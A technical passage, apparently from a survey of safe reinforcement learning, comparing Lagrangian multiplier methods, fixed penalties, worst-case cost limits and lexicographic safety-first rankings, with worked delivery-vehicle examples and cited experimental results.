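The multiplier reacts late. Apart from its starting value, it is the step size times the sum of past excesses, which control engineers know as integral control. After a long violation the sum stays high even when the cost has fallen below the limit, so the vehicle remains too cautious until the sum has come down. Cost and multiplier can then swing up and down, a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add two terms that engineers commonly use to steady such systems. With $\delta_k$ as the excess in round $k$, the update becomes, in simplified form,

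$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_I \sum_{i \le k} \delta_i + K_P\,\delta_k + K_D\,(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1})\Big)$$

The proportional term, with coefficient $K_P$, responds to the current excess. The derivative term, with coefficient $K_D$, responds to how fast the cost is changing, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. With $K_I$ and $K_P$ both at 0.1, no derivative term and the same measured collisions as in the table, the multiplier would be 0.8, 1.4, 1.3 and 0.9 instead of 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0. It rises and falls sooner. In one simulated robot task, Stooke and colleagues found that the cost swung throughout training with the ordinary update and that the new terms damped the swings.

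Other researchers have refined this controller. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a moving average, because the sum grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and includes the two earlier updates as special cases. In the tests for *Saute RL* (2022), however, the three-term controller did not differ significantly from the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning.

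Belouadah and colleagues keep the ordinary multiplier and add a correction that applies only while the policy is over the limit. The correction is smaller when small changes in the policy have a large effect on expected harm, to avoid overshooting.

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, restricts each update to policies close to the current one, so that it can predict the next policy's cost from the current policy's data. Among these, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. This nearly guarantees that the limit is met at every update, but each update needs a slow search, and Stooke and colleagues report that simpler multiplier methods did as well or better in an early comparison. A related method, FOCOPS, first works out the ideal next policy without regard to what the network can represent, then moves the network towards it.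 CRPO has no multiplier and updates the policy to raise the reward when the cost is acceptable and to lower the cost when it is not.

A penalty can also apply only to the excess over the limit, as in a method called P3O:

$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

In the delivery example, A then scores $10 - 5\kappa$, B scores 4 and C scores 0, so B has the highest score whenever $\kappa$ is above 1.2. Penalizing only excess collisions can therefore select a policy that no weight on all collisions would select. The coefficient $\kappa$ has to be large enough, but Belouadah and colleagues warn that large values amplify errors in the estimated direction of improvement. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, square the excess instead, so the penalty grows faster as the violation gets worse.

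All these penalties start only at the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier, a penalty that starts earlier and rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit. It acts like a weight of $1/(\tau s)$, where $s$ is the remaining margin and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 10$, the weight is 0.05 at a margin of 2 collisions, 1 at a margin of 0.1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. It stays at 10 beyond that point. IPO, an older barrier method, needs a policy that is already within the limit before training starts.

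*Saute RL* adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. An ordinary policy acts the same way at a junction whether or not the vehicle has already had four near misses that day. *Saute RL* also aims to keep every episode within the limit, rather than just the average.

### Why state a limit instead of a weight?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. They give three reasons, drawing their examples from deep learning in general.

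There may be no fixed penalty weight that gives the best solution within the limit. One example is to minimise $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit less than 1. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$. A fixed penalty changes the task to minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$, and the minimum is then always at one end of the range. When $c$ is below 1, it is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. When $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, where none of the limit is used. The ordinary multiplier method also fails to converge on this problem unless it is given a strong enough proportional term, of the kind that Stooke and colleagues introduced.

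This objection is weaker in reinforcement learning, where choosing randomly between policies can fill the dips in the trade-off curve. But in the delivery example, a weight of exactly 1 leaves policies A and C tied, so an even mix of the two earns the same weighted reward as sending the vehicle out on policy A every time.

The second reason is the effort of tuning a penalty. In one task, a neural network had to work with at least half of its connections removed. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the problem in one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the 70 per cent target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50 per cent, and the other six pushed it to 75 per cent or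 more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the constrained method's multiplier, 15 landed on the target, with an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the closest penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found one that worked.

Their third reason is accountability. Anyone can check a claim that a vehicle has at most 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, and raising the limit to 8 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight from 1.0 to 0.8 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

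Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are simple to use, suit mild preferences and quantities without a clear threshold, and often give acceptable results with moderate tuning. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate, and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but violate it once deployed. They reply that penalties do not prevent such violations either.

A more direct reply is that the final multiplier is itself a weight. If training settles at $\lambda = 1.0$, a designer who had fixed the penalty at 1.0 would have had the same objective. The duality theorem supports this. Paternain and colleagues state that weights and limits "trace the same Pareto front", but add that the relation between the two is not simple and that a limit is often much easier to specify. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly concludes from the theorem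 that a constrained problem seems no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multiplier.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared fixed weights with a learned multiplier. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large violations of the plant's temperature limits. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5, which were close to the learned values, did much better, but the violations were still larger and more frequent than with the learned multiplier. Much of the improvement therefore came from having roughly the right weight. The rest may have come from adjusting it during training, or from a more exact final value.

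So the multiplier method's main advantage is probably that it finds the weight. The stated limit is still useful after training. If the company buys faster vehicles or moves to a busier town, the old weight may no longer give 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, but the new policy still has to meet that limit.

### When a tiny weight dominates training

The effect of a weight also depends on how the training algorithm processes it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in GRPO, a method widely used to fine-tune language models. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored relative to the group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation.

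Girgis and colleagues first tested a simulated agent that must reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent must also keep its battery charged. They tried nine fixed penalties for stepping on lava, from 0 to 1. When they summed reward and penalties before normalising, the smallest non-zero penalty, 0.01, reduced lava visits to nearly the minimum. Adding a battery penalty of 0.1 did not change this.

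Suppose, for example, that all four attempts in a group reach the goal, for a reward of 1, and one of them touches lava once. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the totals are 0.99, 1, 1 and 1. After normalising, the attempt that touched lava scores −1.73 and the others score 0.58. With a weight of 1, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 1, but the normalised scores are the same. Whenever every attempt earns the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty weight, however small it is.

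To fix this, Girgis and colleagues normalise reward and cost separately and apply the weights afterwards. In the example, the lava penalty would contribute −0.017 at a weight of 0.01 and −1.73 at a weight of 1. With this change, the fixed weights gave gradual control over lava visits, and the agent reached the goal more often. Adjustable multipliers did not correct the problem caused by summing before normalising. With limits of 1 per cent on lava and on low battery, summing first still pushed both rates close to zero early in training, although the multipliers were small. Separate normalisation let the agent use the permitted margin.

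They then fine-tuned a driving model that had already learned from human driving. The limits required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel in 99 per cent of scenes. The table shows results on real scenes. Reward and cost were normalised separately in all the fine-tuned versions. The combined score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a serious violation.

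| Fine-tuning | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Informed fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Limits with multipliers | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the model faster and less safe than before, while the limits made it slower and safer. Most of the gain came from staying on the drivable area, and collisions hardly changed. The informed weights alone closed nearly half the gap in combined score between equal weights and limits. Girgis and colleagues tried only these two sets of weights here, and the informed set gave collisions a weight of 0.1 and the drivable area 0.8, so a wider search might have closed more of the gap. The model with limits also missed all three of its 99 per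 cent targets, although it came close on direction of travel, at 98.9 per cent. A model trained under the same limits with a different algorithm, PPO, avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6 per cent of scenes.

### Limiting the worst episodes

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested how much harm an average limit can hide. They trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards with a cost limit of 25. To control the worst episodes, they replaced the limit on average cost with a limit on the average excess:

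$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C - b)\big] \le 0$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of one episode and $b$ is the budget. Under an average limit, a cheap episode can make up for an expensive one. Here it cannot, because an episode below the budget counts as zero and never as a negative number. (In practice the training allows a small tolerance.)

| Constraint | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
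|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, ordinary multiplier method | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, budget added to the state | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, budget added to the state | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The second system meets its limit, yet more than a third of its episodes exceed 25, typically by a wide margin. The third system differs from the second only in its constraint, which cuts the share of episodes over budget by about three quarters and the reward by only 2 per cent. The third system's reward is 9 per cent lower than that of the ordinary multiplier method. A fourth version, trained for a single budget instead of a range, exceeds 25 in only 0.7 per cent of episodes, but its reward falls to 30.1.

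The excess limit also changes the answer in the delivery example. Suppose A causes exactly 10 collisions per batch of 1,000 trips and C causes none, and the company tosses a coin before each batch to choose between them. Half the batches then exceed 5 collisions by 5, so the average excess is 2.5 and the mix fails. B causes exactly 5 collisions in every batch, so it passes.

*Saute RL* reports a similar contrast in another car task. With an ordinary multiplier, the average cost during training was 16.7, but the worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs above 64. With the safety budget added to the state, the average cost was 0.2, and at least 99 per cent of episodes had no cost.

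### Violations and swings during training

A multiplier that starts at zero grows only after violations occur. The usual convergence proofs also assume that it changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that training may therefore produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compared a new method with two older ones, including a multiplier method, on a simulated quadrotor. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. The older methods took about 10,000, and more than half of their total violation occurred during that period.

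Many theoretical guarantees can hide these violations because they bound the total violation over training but let a safe episode cancel an unsafe one. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not consider unsafe episodes offset in this way to be safe in practice. Their algorithm, for small problems with a finite list of states, bounds the total violation without allowing cancellation. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes allow about ten times the violation.

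*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the average violation can be misleading. In its experiments, the basic multiplier method kept breaking the limit indefinitely, even as its average violation shrank. Changing the step size made the swings faster or slower but not smaller. Similarly, in the delivery example, a smaller step keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the vehicle still alternates between A and C.

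This matters when training ends, because the company has to deploy one policy. Depending on the round in which it stops, it gets either a vehicle that stays parked or one that has twice the permitted collisions. Averaging the parameters of the two networks doesn't solve this, because the resulting policy doesn't behave like a mix of the two. Wolf and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee for the last policy in training, but for a related problem in which the goal is to visit as wide a variety of states as possible.

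Training without any violation requires prior knowledge, such as the known safe policy that the method of Li, Shu and colleagues starts from. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had earlier proved a similar guarantee in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021). If a safe policy exists but is unknown, their second algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed bound, however long training lasts.

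### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose the company sets a limit of 2 collisions per 1,000 trips and requires every parcel to arrive, but even the safest way of delivering them causes 3. The excess is always at least 1, so the multiplier grows in every round, and speed eventually counts for almost nothing. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

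When there are several limits, one that cannot be met can hinder progress on the others. Girgis and colleagues scale their weights to add up to 1, so as the weight on one cost grows, less is left for the reward and the other costs. They warn that progress on some constraints can then stop completely. They know of no reliable way to choose limits that can all be met, but they suggest changing the limits gradually during training. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, they set lower targets for smaller models to avoid impossible limits. A mid-sized model met its target of 90 per cent correct answers in training but scored 80 per cent on the test, so a limit met in training may not be met afterwards.

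### Harms missing from the cost

Someone must still write the cost function, and the multiplier cannot correct errors in it. If the delivery vehicle records a collision only when its front bumper registers an impact, clipping a cyclist with a wing mirror is not counted. Training will then find the fastest policy with at most 5 bumper impacts per 1,000 trips, however many cyclists the mirrors hit. The accountability that Ramirez and colleagues value offers little protection here, because a check that uses the same cost function will also leave out the mirror collisions.

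A limit on a simple cost is easier to explain to people who know nothing about the algorithm. Girgis and colleagues count only whether a violation occurred, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1 per cent of attempts may contain one. The drawback is that a scratched bumper and a fatal crash count equally, as they do in some driving rewards.

A cost that adds up several harms brings back the problem of choosing weights. In one of the simulated car tasks that Moghimi and Ávila Pires used, the standard cost combines entering hazard zones, touching vases and knocking vases into motion. A limit on the total allows more of one harm in exchange for less of another, at a rate set by whoever wrote the cost function. When they gave each harm its own budget and multiplier, one setting achieved a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while the combined version achieved 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. Separate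 budgets let the designer permit more of one harm without permitting more of the others, but the designer must then judge how much of each harm is acceptable.

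## Ranking safety above performance

Ranking safety strictly above speed removes the need to set a cost limit, because the goal of training is to find the fastest policy among the safest ones. Skalse and colleagues recommend this for designers who want a policy to be as safe as possible but do not know what level of safety the environment allows. The ranking is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

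### Filtering out unsafe actions

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate action values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A lexicographic system keeps a separate estimate for each objective. Suppose the delivery vehicle approaches a pedestrian near the kerb and has these estimates for the rest of its trip, with safety measured as minus the expected number of near misses:

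| Action | Safety value | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.10 | 2 |
| Slow down | −0.12 | 5 |
| Swerve past | −0.60 | 9 |

The system first discards every action whose safety value is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best one. With a tolerance of 0.05, the cut-off is −0.15, so swerving drops out. It then compares the other two on minutes saved and slows down. With a tolerance of 0.01 it would brake, and with a tolerance of 0.6 it would swerve. In general, with $\Delta_0(s)$ as the set of all actions, the filter for objective $i$ is

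$$\Delta_i(s) = \Big\{a \in \Delta_{i-1}(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \tau \Big\}$$

A weighted sum can make the same choice here. If each near miss counts as $w$ minutes of delay, the sum favours slowing down for any $w$ between about 8.3 and 150. But if the designer switches from minutes to seconds, the weight must be multiplied by 60, while the filter works as before. The filter's tolerance still depends on the scale of the safety values. When that scale is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best value, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) offers the same option in a recent version of the filter. A proportional tolerance is zero when the safest action has no expected near misses.

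The system also needs the filter while it learns. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving rewards $R_i$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates each estimate by

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the share of the old estimate that each new experience replaces. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm, takes the maximum over all actions. Here it covers only those that pass the filters for more important objectives. Suppose the vehicle saves 1 minute on this step, and from the next state it could save 4 more minutes safely or 9 by swerving. Leaving discounting aside, its estimate should move towards 1 + 4 = 5. Moving towards 10 would credit the action with time that the filter will never let the vehicle save. With a tolerance of zero, this is the algorithm that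 Gábor and colleagues proposed in 1998.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The environment has finitely many states and actions. The rewards are bounded. Either later rewards count for less or every episode eventually ends. The learning rate shrinks slowly enough for the system to keep learning, and the system tries every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions.

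They call the last condition "quite strong" because that gap is generally unknown beforehand. In the example, braking and slowing down differ in safety by 0.02, so the theorem requires a tolerance below 0.02, and the vehicle would have to brake. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, although the speed objective only matters when actions tie on safety. It presumably refers to gaps between unequal values.

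For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove the weaker result that the final policy's shortfall in safety is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.05 near misses per decision could add up to 5 near misses, because the vehicle can use the tolerance again at every step.

Another version of the method adjusts the policy directly. It first finds how safe the policy can become, then uses multipliers to hold safety near that level while improving speed. This closely resembles a cost limit, except that training determines the limit.

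### Tests against constrained methods

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues compared the action filter and two direct versions, LA2C and LPPO, with three constrained methods. RCPO limited the average cost, AproPO set bounds on both reward and cost, and VaR_AC limited the probability that the cost exceeded a set amount. They ran each method ten times in each of three simulated environments.

In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. Among these, the filter earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary unconstrained algorithms. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost further but earned less reward.

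GridNav is a large grid with a goal and unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent 10 per cent of the time. The filter was the safest method but earned no reward. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe, and LA2C and LPPO earned the most, while AproPO did badly on both safety and reward. The filter may have learned correctly to stay away from the goal, since a strict ranking of safety above reward favours doing so if random pushes make every route to the goal slightly risky.

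In the Intersection environment, a car must cross dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 per collision. Every method collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but collected more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their methods "fail gracefully" here, because they improve the less important objective when the most important one is too hard. This is the wrong way for a real car to fail, because a system that has not learned which actions prevent collisions treats them all as equally safe and chooses the quickest.

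The lexicographic methods were designed to minimise cost, whereas the constrained methods only had to keep it within set bounds, so differences in cost partly reflect different goals. All three baselines also separated safety from performance, so the comparison does not test whether a well-tuned fixed penalty would have done as well.

In a separate test on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. Ranking many objectives may therefore be practical, at least in small environments.

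### Counting safety only up to a threshold

If the delivery company ranks safety strictly above performance, it chooses policy C, which keeps the vehicle parked. Policy A has 10 collisions per 1,000 trips and policy B has 5, so the company rejects both, no matter how many minutes they save.

The company can avoid this by giving no credit for reducing collisions below 5 per 1,000 trips. B and C then tie on safety, and the company chooses B because it saves 4 minutes. This rule is called a thresholded lexicographic ordering. If $V_1$ is minus the number of collisions per 1,000 trips, the company compares policies on $\min(V_1, -5)$, which is −10 for A and −5 for both B and C, and uses minutes saved to break ties.

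A tolerance of 5 collisions would also select B, but Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tolerances from thresholds. A tolerance is relative to the best available result, such as arriving at most 20 per cent later than the fastest route allows, whereas a threshold is a fixed limit, such as arriving within 30 minutes. If the safest policy caused 3 collisions, a tolerance of 5 would permit up to 8, but a threshold of 5 would permit only 5.

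When some policy meets every threshold, the ordering has the same solution as a set of cost limits. The two differ when no policy meets every threshold. If the company asks for at most 2 collisions and even the safest delivery policy causes 3, the thresholded ordering still selects that policy. When there are several ranked safety requirements, Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding them as constraints one at a time, in order of importance, until no policy can meet them all.

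A method can be called "lexicographic" and still accept less than the highest possible safety. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train systems from recorded data, reducing cost before they improve reward. While improving reward, they allow any policy within a chosen cost limit, which they enforce with a multiplier. They report fewer safety violations than with constrained methods on simulated tasks. However, their theoretical bound on cost covers the policy at the end of the safety phase, before training for reward changes it.

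### Where thresholds fail

Thresholds make learning harder. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by its immediate reward and the value of the best next action. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation does not hold for thresholded orderings, so the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

The basic algorithm has a known fault when the thresholded objective accumulates over an episode, as a count of near misses does, because the algorithm does not track the running total.

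Tercan and Prabhu found another fault using a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, with a penalty square in between, and going around the penalty square takes four steps instead of two. The ranking puts reaching the goal first and avoiding penalties second, so the agent should take the detour.

The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted for delay. If the threshold is 1, only the last step into the goal meets it. At every earlier step, the agent pursues the goal and ignores the penalty, so it crosses the penalty square. A lower threshold permits the detour around that square but also lets the agent waste time beside the goal. Without discounting, the agent may never go to the goal, because every action appears to meet the threshold as long as the agent could still get there later.

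A tolerance doesn't help. At $\gamma = 0.99$, going straight is worth 0.99 at the start and the detour is worth about 0.970, so the tolerance must be at least 0.0197 to allow the detour. On the square beside the goal, stepping into the goal is worth 1 and bumping into the wall first is worth 0.99, so the tolerance must be below 0.01 or the agent may bump into the wall indefinitely. No single tolerance satisfies both conditions unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, far lower than usual.

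### Giving up continuity

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* approaches rankings through utility theory. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number. The axioms are completeness (the person can compare any two gambles), transitivity (preferences do not run in circles), independence (mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which is better) and continuity:

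$$p \succsim q \succsim r \implies \text{for some } \alpha \in [0,1],\quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q$$

Continuity means that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Suppose $p$ is an early delivery, $q$ a late one and $r$ the death of a pedestrian. Then there is some probability of death at which the company would be indifferent between a late delivery and a gamble that results in either an early delivery or the death.

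The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still lead to maximising an average, but the average is of a list of numbers compared in strict order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a catastrophe, however small, is worse than any gamble among safe outcomes. This contradicts continuity, which requires some gamble between death and an on-time delivery to be exactly as good as a late delivery. Under Safety First, the gamble is worse than a late delivery if it carries any risk of death and better if it carries none. The resulting ranking compares policies on their probability of staying safe and uses the expected reward, given safety, only to break ties.

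In a sequence of events, each event's reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the trip is safe. If that probability is 0.9, a reward of 10 contributes 9.

The paper also proves that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states has a policy that is best from every starting state and never chooses at random. Constrained problems lack this property, as the coin toss between A and C showed. However, the theorem assumes that every objective is discounted, so it does not directly cover the paper's own safety model, which does not discount the probability of staying safe.

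A single score cannot represent a strict ranking of objectives when outcomes vary continuously. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a paper on robot route planning, notes that it can when all costs are whole numbers. For example, if a trip saves between 0 and 60 minutes, subtracting 61 from the minutes saved for each collision always ranks trips with fewer collisions higher. Average collision rates, however, can take any value. Each rate would need its own interval of scores to cover the possible minutes saved, and the number line cannot fit that many separate intervals.

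*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) turns a ranking of objectives with tolerances into a single reward by giving forbidden actions a value of minus infinity. A designer cannot write this reward in advance, because the system must learn the safety values before it can identify the forbidden actions. The method also works for continuous actions, such as steering angles, which a system cannot check one by one.

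### Do safety requirements work this way?

Most safety requirements for vehicles do not fit the Safety First axiom. All driving carries some risk of death, so a company that accepted the axiom would keep its vehicles parked if that were the safest option. The American practice of putting a money value on a statistical life assumes continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that objectives that cannot be traded off "may be less common in practice". The same objection applies to driving systems that rank collisions, traffic rules and comfort in strict order.

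The axiom is more plausible for rules that a system can follow with certainty, such as keeping the doors locked while moving. Many actions then carry exactly zero risk, and the system can choose among them by speed. A cost limit of zero gives the same answer here. The paper suggests another use, confining an AI system to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), but some actions there may carry a slightly higher risk of exposing an unknown flaw.

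Allowing small differences in risk makes a ranking more practical but can make it inconsistent. Suppose three policies cause 0, 4 and 8 collisions and save 0, 3 and 6 minutes. The ranking ignores differences of up to 5 collisions and then prefers the policy that saves more time. In pairwise comparisons, the policy with 4 collisions beats the one with 0, and the policy with 8 beats the one with 4, but the policy with 0 beats the one with 8. The filter avoids this cycle by comparing every policy with the safest one available, and it selects the policy with 4 collisions. If the company then rules out parking, which removes the policy with 0 collisions, the filter selects the one with 8, even though the company was not using the policy it removed.

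A threshold of 5 selects the policy with 4 collisions both times, but it violates the independence axiom. In the earlier example, the company prefers B to C. Suppose half of all trips must follow policy A. Using B for the other half gives an average of 7.5 collisions, and using C gives 5. Only C meets the threshold, so the company should now choose C. The right choice for one half of the trips therefore depends on the policy used for the other half, which is a problem for an algorithm that chooses actions one state at a time.

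### Random outcomes

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) first showed in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that value-based multi-objective algorithms can settle on a dominated policy when the environment is random. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in more detail in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, using a task called Space Traders, in which a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, the ship can take a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or an instant teleporter that succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The goal is to find the fastest policy with at least an 88 per cent chance of completing the round trip.

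The preprint, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), gives the results of 20 training runs:

| Outward leg | Return leg | Success | Average time | Final policy in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 | 1 run |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 runs |
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 | 4 runs |
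| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12.0 | 2 runs |

Only one run ended with the best policy, which is in the top row. The most common result was just as risky and took 5.4 units longer. At planet B, the algorithm chooses the direct route home because it is faster than the indirect route and its 90 per cent chance of success is above the threshold. That figure leaves out the ships that never reached planet B. Two direct legs together succeed only 81 per cent of the time, so the algorithm has to choose the slow outward route to stay above the threshold.

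Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. One deducted a point from the success objective whenever a ship was lost, which helped the algorithm take account of failures on the outward leg. With a learning rate that shrank to zero, all 20 runs found the best policy, but the method failed again when the researchers added one more state between the risky choice and its result. Another algorithm kept statistics on all journeys, including those that never reached planet B. It succeeded on the original task but failed when the researchers swapped the travel times of the two legs.

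The remaining remedy was to commit the agent to a complete policy before departure. With a shrinking learning rate, this method found the best policy in all but one run across all versions of the task. It works because Space Traders has only nine deterministic policies. A task with three actions in each of 20 states would have about 3.5 billion.

Ding and colleagues do not apply this finding to the method of Skalse and colleagues because they classify it as optimising the outcome of each single episode. The method actually ranks policies by averages, but a strict ranking still avoids the problem because it satisfies independence. The safest choice at planet B is therefore the same whatever happened on the way there. The ship would take the indirect route both ways, which is certain to succeed but has the longest average time of any policy.

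### Noisy estimates

Two of the 20 runs ended with a policy below the 88 per cent threshold. Random successes and failures kept changing the value estimates, and a small error can push an unsafe option above a threshold. When Ding and colleagues reduced this noise in the original task by gradually lowering the learning rate, all 20 runs ended with the same wrong policy, the slow one with the direct return leg.

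A small error in estimating an action's safety can cause a large loss. In one published example, one action has values of 10 for a safety-like objective and 5 for performance, while another has 8.5 and 6. The safety threshold is 8.8, so the system should choose the first action. (The published text prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example works only with 8.8.) If noise raises the estimate of 8.5 to 9, the second action appears to meet the threshold, and the system chooses it for its higher performance. The example deducts 100 for missing the threshold, so the true score is −94 instead of 5. An error of 0.5 has caused a loss of 99. With a single reward, an error of 0.5 in one action's value can make the system choose an action that is at most 0.5 worse.

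Even the method that committed to complete policies had this problem when the learning rate stayed constant. In one run, the policy with two direct legs twice looked like the best choice after several lucky journeys in a row, although it fails 19 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues expect neural networks to make the problem worse because their approximations add more errors. They also note that earlier researchers may have missed the problem because the standard test environments contained little randomness.

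Lexicographic filters have a similar weakness. In the pedestrian example, slowing down passes the filter by 0.03. If noise raises the estimate for braking from −0.10 to −0.06, the cut-off rises to −0.11, slowing down no longer passes, and the vehicle brakes.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Ding and colleagues recommend trying methods that adjust the whole policy, because these do not choose each action separately from local values. Tercan and Prabhu developed one. At each update, training estimates a gradient for each objective, meaning the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to improve that objective fastest. If the gradient for speed, $g_2$, conflicts with the gradient for safety, $g_1$, a simple projection removes the part that would reduce safety:

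$$d = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1 \qquad \text{when } g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$$

With $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 3)$, the update direction is $(0, 3)$. A very small step in this direction leaves safety unchanged, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that a step of ordinary size can still reduce it. Their method therefore turns the update further towards safety, by an angle the designer chooses.

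In one maze, where avoiding penalty squares came first and speed second, 7 of 10 seeds produced a policy that succeeded in 90 of 100 test episodes. In another, where reaching the goal came first, only 4 of 10 did. The older thresholded methods fail on both kinds of task, but this method is still unreliable because it failed on most seeds in the second maze.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LPPG-RL* that earlier methods for continuous actions need thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards. By default, their method uses projections without such thresholds. Some updates train only the most important objectives, so that training for speed does not stop safety from improving. In a two-dimensional navigation task, they report better and more stable results than LPPO and the method of Tercan and Prabhu. The projection relies on estimated gradients, so if the estimate for safety is wrong,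 an update that should leave safety unchanged can reduce it.

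## Learning several trade-offs with vector rewards

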